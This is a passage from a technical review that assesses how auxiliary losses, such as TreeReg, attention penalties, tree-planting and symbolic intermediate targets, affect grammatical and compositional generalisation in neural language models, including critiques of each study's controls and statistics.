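On MoNLI, the paper's table gives 43.5% with TreeReg and 1.9% for the plain model, a gain of 41.6 points, although the abstract says 41.2. The introduction also mentions gains of up to 3.2 points on BLiMP, while the largest gain over a matching plain model in the tables is 2.6. These discrepancies matter little compared with the low MoNLI baseline. A score of 1.9% is far worse than guessing, so the plain model must have made the same mistake almost every time, probably by treating negated sentences as if "not" were absent. TreeReg prevented much of this, but 43.5% is still lower than the model's score before any fine-tuning, which was about what a constant answer would get. The TreeReg model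 had therefore avoided a bad shortcut without learning how negation works.

The fine-tuning was also weak. Accuracy on MultiNLI was 66–68%, compared with about 84% for BERT, a smaller model from 2018. A better-trained plain model might not have used the same shortcut, and a single run can't rule that out.

### The random-parse control

Nandi and colleagues repeated the BLLIP experiment with random trees to find out whether the gains depend on correct ones. They split each sentence at a random point, then split each part the same way, and so on.

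| Model | SyntaxGym | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| TreeReg with random trees | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| TreeReg with parser's trees | 80.0 | 74.8 |

On SyntaxGym, random trees brought no gain, so the whole improvement of about eight points seems to require trees that match the grammar. On BLiMP, random trees still produced 1.2 of the 2.6 points gained. Nandi and colleagues attribute the difference to BLiMP's coarser method of comparing whole sentences, but this doesn't explain why random trees would help at all. The 1.2 points may be a general benefit of adding a loss, which could for example make the hidden states more varied, or may be noise between runs. In either case, only 1.4 points of the BLiMP gain can be credited to correct trees.

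This control is better than any in the studies of the previous two regularisers, but its random trees have no connection with the words of the sentence. The network can't learn to predict them, so it does best on average by giving every possible split the same score. The control therefore mostly discourages any tree shape, rather than producing hidden states with a consistent but wrong one. A second control with a simple rule, such as always splitting off the first word, would test whether any consistent tree helps.

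The control also doesn't show whether any benefit from the grammatical information in correct trees comes through the tree-shaped states at layer 12. Those states might help later layers predict the next word. Or learning to find phrase boundaries might improve the earlier layers, in which case the particular arrangement of vectors at layer 12 would be incidental. Correct trees would beat random ones in either case.

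One way to separate them is to train the model to predict phrase boundaries through a small extra output, which is discarded after training, without constraining the angles between hidden states. If SyntaxGym scores rose just as much, the tree-shaped geometry would not be the reason for the gain. Another way is to disturb the outputs of the two regularised heads in the trained model and see whether the gain disappears. Nandi and colleagues report neither experiment.

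### What changed inside the network

There is good evidence that TreeReg changed the hidden states as intended. On Penn Treebank sentences, the plain model's average independence score was 0.66 for real phrases and 0.65 for other word sequences. The TreeReg model's scores were 1.29 and 0.98, so the difference grew from 0.01 to 0.31. But the score for non-phrases also rose by half, which means the vectors became more different from one another in general. That could affect performance for reasons unrelated to trees. The paper doesn't report the random-tree model's scores, which would help to test this.

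The trained model also works as a parser. Nandi and colleagues split each sentence at the highest-scoring point, then split each part the same way until only single words remained. They compared the resulting phrases with reference parses using F1, a measure that is 100 for a perfect match.

| Parser | BLLIP | Penn Treebank | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeReg, from scratch | 95.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
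| TreeReg, Sheared Llama | 94.6 | 89.1 | 94.5 |
| Dedicated parser | – | 94.7 | 87.7 |

The network has learned to find phrases in new sentences, even in questions, which are rare in news text. Testing on new sentences makes this a better manipulation check, but the test relies on the same scores as the loss. A tree projection would have been more independent.

For the model trained from scratch, Nandi and colleagues also recovered parses from the same heads at every layer. The parses were nearly random at layer 1, improved steadily up to layer 12, where TreeReg acted, and were nearly random again by layer 16. They conclude that the later layers use the syntactic information from layer 12 to compute something else, but the result is equally consistent with the later layers discarding that information.

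Recovering a parse from a model's hidden states is weak evidence that the model uses syntax. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recover parse trees from the hidden states of 32 language models. Manning and Murty also co-wrote the paper. The main probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Even when a probe found the link that mattered for a test sentence, such as the one between subject and verb, its success matched the model's only 40–60% of the time.

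So a measure of syntactic structure can fail to predict grammar scores across models even though training on a related measure improves those scores. Both can be true because the 32 models differ in size, design and training data, all of which may affect BLiMP scores more than parse recovery does. The TreeReg experiment holds those things constant and changes the loss. But the failure to predict scores across models means that TreeReg's high parsing scores can't by themselves explain its gains.

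### Earlier attempts, related models and larger scale

In *BabyLM Challenge*, a Stanford student project that Murty co-advised, Little and Ravoson had tried to reward tree-like computation without supplying parses. Their loss, built directly from tree projections, rewarded a network when the best tree found for a sentence scored better than a random one. With a weight of 0.1, the added loss was about 0.01, against a task loss of around 5, and had little effect. With a weight of 10, the network became much more tree-like, but its BLiMP accuracy never exceeded 54%, compared with 69% for the plain model and 50% for guessing. They cut sentences to ten words and stopped runs early, so the result is only suggestive, but it shows that a network can score well on a measure of tree structure while becoming less accurate on a grammar test.

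Syntactic language models use parse trees more directly. They are trained on text that includes the tree's brackets, and learn to predict the brackets along with the words. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, trained many such models on BLLIP, including two with trivial trees, one that always grouped words from the left, as in "(((Write an) essay) quickly)", and one that always grouped them from the right. Unlike random trees, these are easy to learn, so they are close to the second sham that TreeReg lacks.

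| Trees in the training text | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|
| None | 64.1 |
| Parser's trees | 73.1 |
| Always left-branching | 54.2 |
| Always right-branching | 42.5 |

The model trained with correct trees scored nine points above the plain model and 31 above the right-branching model, so correct trees helped and trivial trees did serious harm. This supports the view that trees must match the grammar, at least when the model has to write them out. The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing only with the right-branching model would overstate the benefit of correct trees. Plain models also differ from one study to another. The one here scored 64.1, while Nandi and colleagues' plain model, with a different size and training set-up, scored 71.9 on the same test after training on the same collection. That difference is nearly as large as TreeReg's gain.

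Correct trees were not sufficient either. Zhao and colleagues tested 16 models that explicitly compute a vector for each phrase from the vectors of its parts. The models' SyntaxGym scores ranged from 40.8 to 82.4. The four worst models used a small separate module to combine the parts of a phrase, however many there were, and scored lower than the model without trees.

In some of the models, once the network had composed a phrase, it no longer had access to the phrase's separate words. Where every phrase had two parts, this restriction raised SyntaxGym scores by 0.7 to 2.3 points. But it made the models much worse at summarising news articles. In one pair of models, adding the restriction lowered the average summary score (word overlap with a reference summary) from 20.3 to 16.0, below the plain model's 18.8. The best summariser, at 20.9, had brackets in its text but no forced composition.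 Forcing a network to rely on compositional representations can therefore help with grammar but hurt performance on other tasks, which is an argument for applying a soft penalty to only a few heads.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of TreeReg, but two studies from 2026 test related methods in larger models. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, added a branch to Qwen-2.5-7B that gives the model a parse of its input. Averaged over five runs, BLiMP accuracy was 83.1% with a strong parser and 80.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. It fell to 78.3% with a weaker parser, 74.4% with random trees and 60.6% with permuted trees. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from coherent structure and not from the extra capacity. But their model also uses the trees at test time, so a wrong tree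 is partly a corrupted input. Scores on a reading test also fell, from 84.0% with the strong parser to 52.6% with permuted trees. The 2.3-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning is the fairer estimate of the benefit.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, trained models with brackets in their text at up to one billion parameters. They also included models with meaningless "pause" tokens between the words, which give the network additional computation but no grammar. Among their 100-million-parameter models, they tested one with shuffled brackets too:

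| 100-million-parameter model | SyntaxGym | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| One pause after each word | 75.1 | 70.9 |
| Two pauses after each word | 77.0 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled brackets | 76.6 | 67.8 |
| Correct brackets | 81.4 | 81.0 |

The shuffled brackets kept more than half of the SyntaxGym gain but lowered the BLiMP score, whereas the sham in the TreeReg control helped only on BLiMP. Both results can be right, because brackets in the text and a loss on hidden states are different interventions. But SyntaxGym scores can also change a great deal with the details of training, so a difference between two single runs is weak evidence. An earlier 500-million-parameter model with correct brackets, trained on a version of the news data with many duplicates, scored only 63.1. After Wang and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained with different settings, the same kind of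 model scored 83.4.

The plain model with one billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, scored 88.0 on SyntaxGym, higher than any of Nandi and colleagues' models. Adding correct brackets raised this to 90.0 and the BLiMP score from 79.7 to 81.8. Across 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, the best model with brackets averaged 55.9%, compared with 53.2% for the plain model and 55.8% for the model with two pauses after each word. Extra computation could therefore explain nearly all of the benefit on those tests, but not the gain on SyntaxGym, where both pause models did worse than the plain one. Wang and colleagues offer three untested explanations for why brackets help. One is that predicting them is a second task that teaches the model grammar, which could also explain TreeReg's gains.

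## Rewarding and penalising attention to syntactic neighbours

Trained transformers often contain attention heads that follow grammar. At a verb, for example, such a head may put most of its weight on the verb's subject. TreeReg acts on the outputs of attention heads, but two other experiments added a loss term on the attention weights themselves. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that penalising attention to grammatically linked words made the language model BERT worse at grammar. Rewarding that attention did not clearly improve its grammar and made it much worse at predicting words. Yoshida, Someya and Oseki (2024), in *Tree-Planted Transformers*, trained one head of a GPT-2-sized model to follow the parse, and the model's SyntaxGym score rose by more than five points. The results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the two loss terms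 differed greatly in strength and the studies used different tests.

### The loss term in BERT

A dependency parse links each word to the word it modifies, called its parent. In "birds build ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "birds" and "nests" is "build". During training, BERT learns to guess a hidden 15% of the tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. If "nests" is hidden, "build" and "ugly" are good clues, so attention between linked words should be useful.

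For two linked words i and j, Chen and colleagues define a score

γ(i, j) = max α_ij + max α_ji

where α_ij is the attention weight from word i to word j, and each maximum runs over every head in every layer. If the strongest weight from "nests" to "ugly" in any head is 0.6, and the strongest weight from "ugly" to "nests" is 0.3, the score is 0.9. The score enters the loss as

total loss = masked-word loss + λ × (sum of γ over all linked pairs)

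A positive λ penalises attention between linked words and a negative λ rewards it.

Taking the maximum over heads makes the penalty constrain the network more than the reward does. Avoiding the penalty requires a low weight between linked words in all 144 of BERT's heads, while the reward requires only one strong head for each direction of a link.

The score is also a sum, not an average, so even a small λ can have a large effect. The penalised runs used λ = 0.001. A full input of 512 tokens contains perhaps 400 words, and each link can score up to 2, so the penalty could reach about 0.8, which is large compared with a masked-word loss of about 1.8. Chen and colleagues don't state the size of λ for the rewarded runs.

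### Structure appears before grammar

Chen and colleagues treated the attention weights as a crude parser to see when this structure develops in ordinary training. For each word, they checked whether the other word with the strongest attention connection to it in a given head was its syntactic parent. They used the best head for each type of grammatical link. The share of words whose parent is correctly identified is called the unlabelled attachment score.

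BERT's loss drops steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attachment score jumps at the start of this drop and then levels off. BLiMP accuracy begins a sharp rise soon afterwards, while the loss is still falling. The order was the same in all three seeds. The jumps also remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the average weight on the correct word, so counting answers as right or wrong does not explain them.

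Grammar might come second because it depends on the attention structure, or because it takes longer to learn from the same text. The loss term can help distinguish these explanations. When the penalty was on throughout training, neither jump clearly occurred.

### Necessary, but not better in excess

The table gives averages over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which researchers fine-tune a model before testing it.

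| Model | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Penalised | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The penalised model was 7 points behind the plain one on BLiMP at 100,000 steps and 13 points behind at 300,000, but over the same period it nearly caught up on GLUE. The lasting damage was therefore to grammar and word prediction, which is better evidence that grammar needs this structure than a general loss of ability would be. With three seeds per model, each BLiMP difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so the numbers alone are not decisive. The penalised model also stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing,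 so it must have handled part of the grammar in some other way.

A later study, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), strengthens the case for necessity. It applied a version of the penalty to two-layer GPT-2-style models, which read only from left to right. The attachment score fell almost to zero by the end of training. After the point where the structure would normally have appeared, BLiMP scores were highest with no penalty, lower with λ = 0.001 and lowest with λ = 0.01.

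Grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest words no longer received most of the attention in the penalised model. A model that makes poor use of nearby words might fail at grammar for that reason alone. Neither study tests this with a sham regulariser, such as a penalty on attention between unlinked words that are the same distance apart. Aoyama and Wilcox did train models with a penalty on a different attention pattern, in which a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word that followed it. This could have served as a partial control, but they report its effect on how well models use earlier context, not on BLiMP.

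Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their loss term may have changed something closely tied to the attention pattern as well as the pattern itself. They point out that when they moved the jump in attention structure earlier or later, the jump in grammatical ability still followed it. This supports a link between the two, but the grammatical jump could instead depend on something else that moved with the attention structure.

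Extra structure can hurt performance. The rewarded runs had a loss 0.62 higher than the plain model's at both checkpoints. At 100,000 steps, the typical probability assigned to the correct word was about 9% instead of 17%. GLUE scores were 15 points lower at 100,000 steps and 11 points lower at 300,000. BLiMP accuracy was level at the first checkpoint and two points higher at the second, a difference smaller than the plain model's standard error of five points. In the class selectivity experiment, weakening the natural structure could improve accuracy, but here word prediction got worse whether attention to syntactic neighbours was constantly rewarded or constantly penalised.

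One explanation is that grammar requires the attention structure to reach some threshold, beyond which more of it adds nothing. The rewarded runs fit this idea, because their BLiMP scores began to climb before the attachment score had levelled off. A threshold would also explain a result from 25 publicly released BERT models that differ only in their random seed. Across these models, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attachment score and either BLiMP accuracy or loss. If all 25 had passed the threshold, the remaining differences in structure would not matter. (The R² values in the paper, −317 for BLiMP and −2821 for loss, can't come from an ordinary fitted line, whose R² on its own data is never negative, so they don't show how weak the relationship is.)

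A diagnostic can thus be useless for choosing among trained networks even when the structure it measures is necessary, because all of them may have enough of it. In that case, only removing the structure during training will show that it is needed.

### Why timing matters

When the penalty was on from the start, BERT's loss had a different early drop, at about 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an "alternative strategy" that the penalised model learns in place of syntactic attention. At that point the model begins to guess words better from long contexts, and only later from short ones. They suggest that the model relies on the wider passage's topic instead of local grammar. The evidence for this is indirect, but the drop gave them a reason to switch the penalty off at different times.

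Switching off the penalty on attention to syntactic neighbours after 3,000 steps made the jump in attention structure come sooner and grow larger than in ordinary training. Switching it off around 6,000 steps, while the alternative strategy was developing, produced the worst models on every measure. When the penalty lasted much longer, the jump never came, even after the penalty was removed, but these models did better than those trained with the penalty until about 6,000 steps. λ was 0.001 in every case. A study that keeps its regulariser on throughout training could therefore miss both the benefit and the harm it causes at particular stages.

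The benefit of early suppression is small. The loss at 100,000 steps was 1.75, compared with 1.77 for the plain model, and Chen and colleagues chose to suppress the structure for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest loss at that checkpoint. The plain model had no comparable setting to tune, so part of the gain may be luck. By 300,000 steps both losses were 1.55 and no difference in quality was statistically significant. Brief suppression may have made training faster, but it did not produce a better final model. The two kinds of model still differed in their predictions, by more than plain models with different seeds differ from each other. Chen and colleagues had planned a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because training became numerically unstable in some runs.

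### Tree-planting

Yoshida and colleagues gave the network a graded target instead of a reward that keeps increasing with attention. Their method, tree-planting, counts the number of links, D, in the parse between the next word and each earlier word. The earlier word's target attention weight is proportional to e^(−D), so each additional link divides it by about 2.7.

Suppose three earlier words are at distances 1, 2 and 3. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553. Dividing each by the total gives target weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

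The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target weights S and the head's actual weights W:

tree loss = Σ S × log(S / W)

The tree loss is zero when the head matches the target exactly. A head that gave each of the three words a weight of one third would have a tree loss of 0.27, which would add 0.13 to the next-word loss at λ = 0.5.

The target depends on a word that the model has not read yet. In "The author next to the senators is good", the head's target at "senators" is based on the position of "is" in the parse. "Author" is the subject of "is" and one link away from it, so the head learns to attend to "author" when the model must predict either "is" or "are". The model can't always predict the next word, so it can't match every target. To keep the loss low, it must learn what grammatical connections the next word is likely to have. The model needs a parser only during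 training.

Yoshida and colleagues trained models with the smallest GPT-2 architecture (12 layers of 12 heads) from scratch on 1.8 million sentences from BLLIP. They applied the loss to one head in the last layer, with λ = 0.5. Each result is the average of two seeds.

| Target for the head | SyntaxGym | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 ± 0.3 | 47.5 |
| Random distances | 69.0 ± 1.0 | 47.4 |
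| Distance in word order | 70.1 ± 3.5 | 47.3 |
| Dependency parse | 77.1 ± 0.2 | 47.7 |
| Constituency parse | 75.8 ± 0.0 | not comparable |
| Constituency parse, two branches at a time | 73.0 ± 1.8 | not comparable |

(The constituency parser splits text into words differently, which changes the perplexity.)

The random distances come from the same distribution as the real ones but, like TreeReg's random trees, are impossible to learn. The other control, distance in word order, is a simple, consistent target of the kind the TreeReg experiment lacked. Compared with the plain model, dependency parses raised the score by 5.4 points, while random distances lowered it by 2.7 and word-order distance did not improve it.

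With only two seeds, the small ± values for the plain and dependency models could easily be luck, since the word-order model's is 3.5. Pooling all six rows gives a spread between runs of about 1.7 points, which makes the gain roughly two to three standard errors, depending on how the ± values were calculated. The choice of head and λ also came from preliminary experiments. If those used SyntaxGym, the 77.1 is slightly too high.

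SyntaxGym scores peaked at λ = 0.5 among the five values tested, from 0 to 1, so putting more weight on the parse than that reduced the grammatical benefit. Perplexity got steadily worse as λ increased. Yoshida and colleagues also tried planting up to 12 heads, either all in the last layer or one in each of several layers. Every version beat the plain model, but none beat a single planted head. They suggest that extra planted heads duplicate information and leave less capacity for other things, such as word meanings.

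The dependency model beat the plain one on five of SyntaxGym's six groups of tests. The exception was garden-path sentences, such as "The dog walked on the beach chased after a bird". Readers tend to take "walked" as the main verb and are then surprised by "chased". In SyntaxGym's test, a model should give "chased" a higher probability after "The dog seen on the beach", which is unambiguous. Yoshida and colleagues think that a head trained to attend to "dog" when the main verb is coming may make the model less sensitive to the ambiguity. Similarly, Aoyama and Wilcox's penalised models were worse at grammar, but their word probabilities tended to predict human reading times better than the plain model's did. Training attention to follow the parse may therefore improve a model's grammar but make it less like a human reader.

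*GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds the structure into the model, which constructs a dependency graph as it generates text and uses features of the graph to adjust its attention weights. This improved syntactic generalisation while keeping perplexity close to that of ordinary transformers. Unlike tree-planting, GiLT still needs the graph after training.

### Why the two results differ

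The best-supported explanation is the strength of the term. The values of λ can't be compared directly, since one multiplies a sum and the other an average, but the cost in word prediction gives a rough common scale. The reward raised BERT's loss by 0.62. Tree-planting raised perplexity from 47.5 to 47.7, which is an increase of only 0.004 in the loss. A network that minimises the total has little reason to accept a task loss 0.62 higher unless the reward returns about as much, so the reward was probably strong enough to dominate training. (It may also have made training less stable, which could raise the loss by itself.)

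The shape of the target adds to this difference. BERT's reward keeps growing until the weight on a linked word reaches 1, whereas the tree-planting target in the example above stops at 0.67 and leaves the rest for more distant words. The reward strength used for BERT may therefore be far past a peak like the one at λ = 0.5. Training BERT with several much weaker rewards would test this.

The choice of benchmark explains much of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues used BLiMP, while Yoshida and colleagues used SyntaxGym. Nandi and colleagues tested TreeReg on both and found a gain of 8.1 points on SyntaxGym but only 2.6 on BLiMP. If tree-planting had the same ratio, its 5.4-point gain on SyntaxGym would correspond to about 1.7 points on BLiMP, which three BERT runs per condition could not reliably detect. The rewarded BERT's two-point lead at 300,000 steps is consistent with a gain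 of that size or with none, so the experiments don't clearly contradict each other on grammar. Yoshida and colleagues tested nothing like GLUE, where the reward did most harm.

The number of heads involved is a less convincing explanation. It could account for some of the harm from the penalty, because the penalty restricts all 144 heads, whereas a few heads are enough to get most of the reward. But planting 12 heads still beat planting none, and perplexity showed no consistent trend with the number of heads. Other evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues combined ordinary heads with heads restricted by the tree, in models trained on text with brackets. The combination gave the lowest perplexity at both model sizes, but with 500 million parameters it lowered both SyntaxGym and BLiMP scores. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) studied a design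 that restricts every head to phrases that the network learns to identify. The network mostly learned to avoid the restriction. From the fourth layer up it behaved almost exactly like an ordinary transformer, and it was only slightly better at detecting agreement errors. Restricting many heads may therefore do little if the network can learn to loosen the restriction.

The type of model also seems to matter less than strength. The penalty harmed grammar in both BERT and left-to-right models. None of these studies tried the reward in a left-to-right model or tree-planting in BERT, so a difference is possible. The tree-planting target is designed around the next word, which may make it especially useful to a model that predicts that word.

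The amount of training could matter more. Tree-planting made ten passes through BLLIP's 42 million tokens, about 420 million in total, whereas BERT had processed about 13 billion by step 100,000 (the paper gives 13 million, but 100,000 batches of 256 sequences with 512 tokens each make 13 billion). Tree-planting therefore used only as many tokens as BERT's first 3,200 steps. The reward, too, improved BERT's word prediction early in training and harmed it only later. Encouraging attention to syntactic neighbours may help most before a model has developed heads that do this by itself. The comparison is rough, because tree-planting used small batches of single sentences and so made about 70,000 updates, not 3,200.

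Attention heads need a minimum amount of text before they follow grammar. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long. The attachment score rose sharply only once the dataset was large enough, and models with less data overfitted first. Their largest dataset has under 8 million tokens, less than a fifth of BLLIP. If the threshold is similar for left-to-right models, the plain model of Yoshida and colleagues had enough text to form some syntactic heads, and tree-planting strengthened that structure or made it appear sooner. More text can have a similar effect on the SyntaxGym score. GPT-2, trained without parses on about 250 times as much text, scored 78.4, slightly above the tree-planted model.

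### Do finished models use these heads?

Attention structure that a model needed to learn grammar may no longer matter after training. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested this in GPT-2 small, using four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. They gave the model sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 means it behaves as if the window were.

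The unmodified model scored 0.94. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four syntactic heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the score fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. They compared this drop with the effect of redirecting four random heads. On the word pairs, the random heads had the larger effect in 12% of resampled comparisons, which is too often to conclude that the syntactic heads matter more. On a second measure, which uses the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just under their 5% threshold. The test covers only 48 sentences with one construction, so it could miss a moderate effect.

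Some evidence also suggests that such heads influence trained models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* reports that amplifying the output of three heads in the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B improved or maintained accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap items, which test links such as the one between "what" and the missing object after "see" in "what did you see". Amplification also improved results on an inference test designed to catch models that rely on superficial grammatical cues.

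Timkey and Linzen suggest two reasons for the weak effect in GPT-2. Other parts of the network may carry the same information about the subject, or the heads may have helped the model learn early in training and since become largely redundant. The second explanation fits the results of Chen and colleagues, who intervened during training, but Timkey and Linzen could not test it directly because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

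As with TreeReg, the gain from tree-planting might come from better earlier layers rather than from the regularised head. The planted head is in the last layer, so it can match its target only if the layers below supply information about the parse, and other heads can use that information too. Yoshida and colleagues report no test with the planted head switched off.

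## Supervising intermediate results with symbolic targets

An auxiliary loss can also require hidden states to carry the intermediate results of a symbolic procedure, without constraining their shape. A network that computes (1 + 2) × 4, for example, might have to represent the sum, 3, on the way to the answer, 12. Such losses have produced some of the largest gains on new combinations, including a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% on hard SCAN tests. But they also give the network extra labels, and these account for most of the gain in the experiments that come closest to separating the effect of the labels from that of the loss itself.

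### Counting repetitions in SCAN

The maximum-compound-divergence (MCD) splits of SCAN keep the individual words about equally common in training and testing but make their combinations as different as possible. In the first split, training includes "jump around left thrice" and "jump opposite left twice" but no command of the form "jump around left twice". *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (Jiang and Bansal, 2021) started from a small transformer that scored 95.8% on the "jump" test but under 8% on each MCD split. Given "jump around left twice", it often produced the actions for "jump around left thrice", which it had seen in training.

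They therefore trained the network to output two extra sequences alongside the actions. One counts the repetitions still to come, and the other counts the actions left in the current repetition. For "jump left twice", the targets are:

| Action | LTURN | JUMP | LTURN | JUMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions still to come | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions left in this repetition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A short program computes both counters from SCAN's grammar. At each step, the network receives its own earlier predictions for all three sequences as input. The test accuracies were:

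| Test | Without counters | With both counters (five seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| MCD1 | 7.7 | 99.9 ± 0.2 |
| MCD2 | 3.3 | 90.1 ± 6.5 |
| MCD3 | 6.1 | 98.2 ± 3.2 |
| Length | 0.0 | 100 in every run |

The low baseline may understate what a plain transformer can do, since tuning alone can greatly change scores on SCAN and COGS, but the effect is still very large. The results were least stable on MCD2, which also withholds some ways of joining two commands with "after". The counters help little there because they track progress only within a single command.

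Jiang and Bansal also tested each counter separately, on the development sets:

| | MCD1 | MCD2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counters | 10.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Repetitions only | 16.0 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Actions only | 43.2 | 14.2 | 24.6 |
| Both | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The two counters together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. A likely reason is that together they identify the network's exact place in the command. In "jump left twice", the action counter shows whether to turn or jump next, and the repetition counter shows whether to stop after the jump.

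Counter labels mattered more than the number of training commands. The network scored 97.8% on MCD1 when trained on 418 commands, all with counters, but only 72.7% when trained on all 8,365 commands with counters for just 418 of them. Jiang and Bansal think the commands without counters encouraged the network to memorise whole commands.

These results don't show that the hidden states became more compositional. The network reads its own counters back at test time, so it has a running tally in its input. Across several variants of the network, accuracy on the actions was almost equal to accuracy on the repetition counter, and Jiang and Bansal conclude that the actions depend on the counters. But the actions may depend on the tally in the input rather than on any change in the hidden states. Testing a network that predicts the counters during training but never reads them back would separate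 these explanations, and Jiang and Bansal report no such test.

### Describing the rules of a puzzle

An earlier experiment used labels that the network does not read back. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) generated puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test. The network receives a three-by-three grid of images with one missing and chooses the missing image from eight candidates. Each puzzle follows one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For instance, the rule "progression, shape, colour" means that the shades of the shapes change steadily along a row or column.

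The auxiliary task was to predict a description of the puzzle, called a meta-target, consisting of 12 yes-or-no labels. The labels record which objects, attributes and relations occur in the rules, but not which relation goes with which attribute. The loss for this task was given a weight, β, of 10, and β = 0 means training without it. In the table, "familiar" means unseen puzzles built like the training puzzles, and "new" means puzzles that need something withheld from training. Random guessing gives 12.5% accuracy.

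| Withheld from training | Familiar, β = 0 | New, β = 0 | Familiar, β = 10 | New, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 |
| Pairs of rules | 63.9 | 41.9 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| Whole rules | 63.4 | 19.0 | 80.0 | 20.1 |
| All rules about shape colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 13.0 |
| Upper half of colour or size values | 69.3 | 17.2 | 93.6 | 15.5 |

The best-known result is the rise in accuracy on new attribute pairs from 27.2% to 51.7%. Accuracy on familiar puzzles rose more, so the gap between familiar and new puzzles grew slightly, from 19.5 to 21.7 points. The network became better at the puzzles in general, and most of the improvement carried over to new pairs. For pairs of rules, the gap shrank from 22.0 to 18.2 points, which is modest evidence that the symbolic targets specifically help with recombination.

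The network learned to combine familiar rules in new ways, but it gained almost nothing when it had to build a new rule from a familiar relation, object and attribute. Building a new rule this way is also compositional generalisation, and the description includes all three parts.

Barrett and colleagues also found that the network answered 87.4% of puzzles correctly when its description was right and 34.8% when its description was wrong. Some puzzles are easier both to describe and to answer, so this difference doesn't show that the answers depended on the descriptions.

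### Information that the network need not use

Grounded SCAN (gSCAN) places an agent in a grid of coloured shapes and gives it commands such as "walk to the big square". *Think before you act* (Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt, 2020) added a loss for predicting the target object's location, which the benchmark's creators had already tried without a clear gain. In the new version, the model predicts the location before the agent acts, then uses the prediction to weight the grid information that the decoder, the part of the network that produces actions, receives.

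| Test | No location loss | Original location loss | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 55.0 ± 39.4 | 61.2 ± 30.1 | 87.3 ± 4.4 |
| Red squares | 23.5 ± 21.8 | 11.7 ± 5.1 | 79.8 ± 11.0 |
| Relative size | 35.0 ± 2.4 | 50.5 ± 14.1 | 52.8 ± 10.0 |

(The paper calls the ± values standard errors, but some are too large for that and must be standard deviations.)

The benefit depended on what was new in the test. Accuracy more than tripled on the red squares, where the network had to combine a colour and a shape that it knew from other targets. The new version did no better than the original loss on the relative-size test, which uses "small" for a circle of a size never called small in training. It brought no improvement on the tests where the difficulty lies in moving rather than in finding the target. Jiang and Bansal's counters, which track movement, raised accuracy on one of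 gSCAN's adverb tests, but only from 14.0% to 28.0%.

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt then removed the weighting and kept the loss. In one variant, the network still located the red square in 65% of cases but produced the right actions in only 19%. The network represented the intermediate result, but its decoder made little use of it.

Research on teaching networks to execute algorithms has run into the same problem. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) explains that the training data often include "hints", the intermediate states of an algorithm such as a sorting procedure, and that hints also help researchers check whether a network follows the algorithm. But *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that training on hints mostly lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

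*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) offers two reasons. First, a network trained on the hints for insertion sort struggled to learn how its predicted hints related to its final output. Second, the algorithm's steps may not suit a network well. Insertion sort places one item at a time, whereas a network trained without hints settled almost all of its output in the first few steps.

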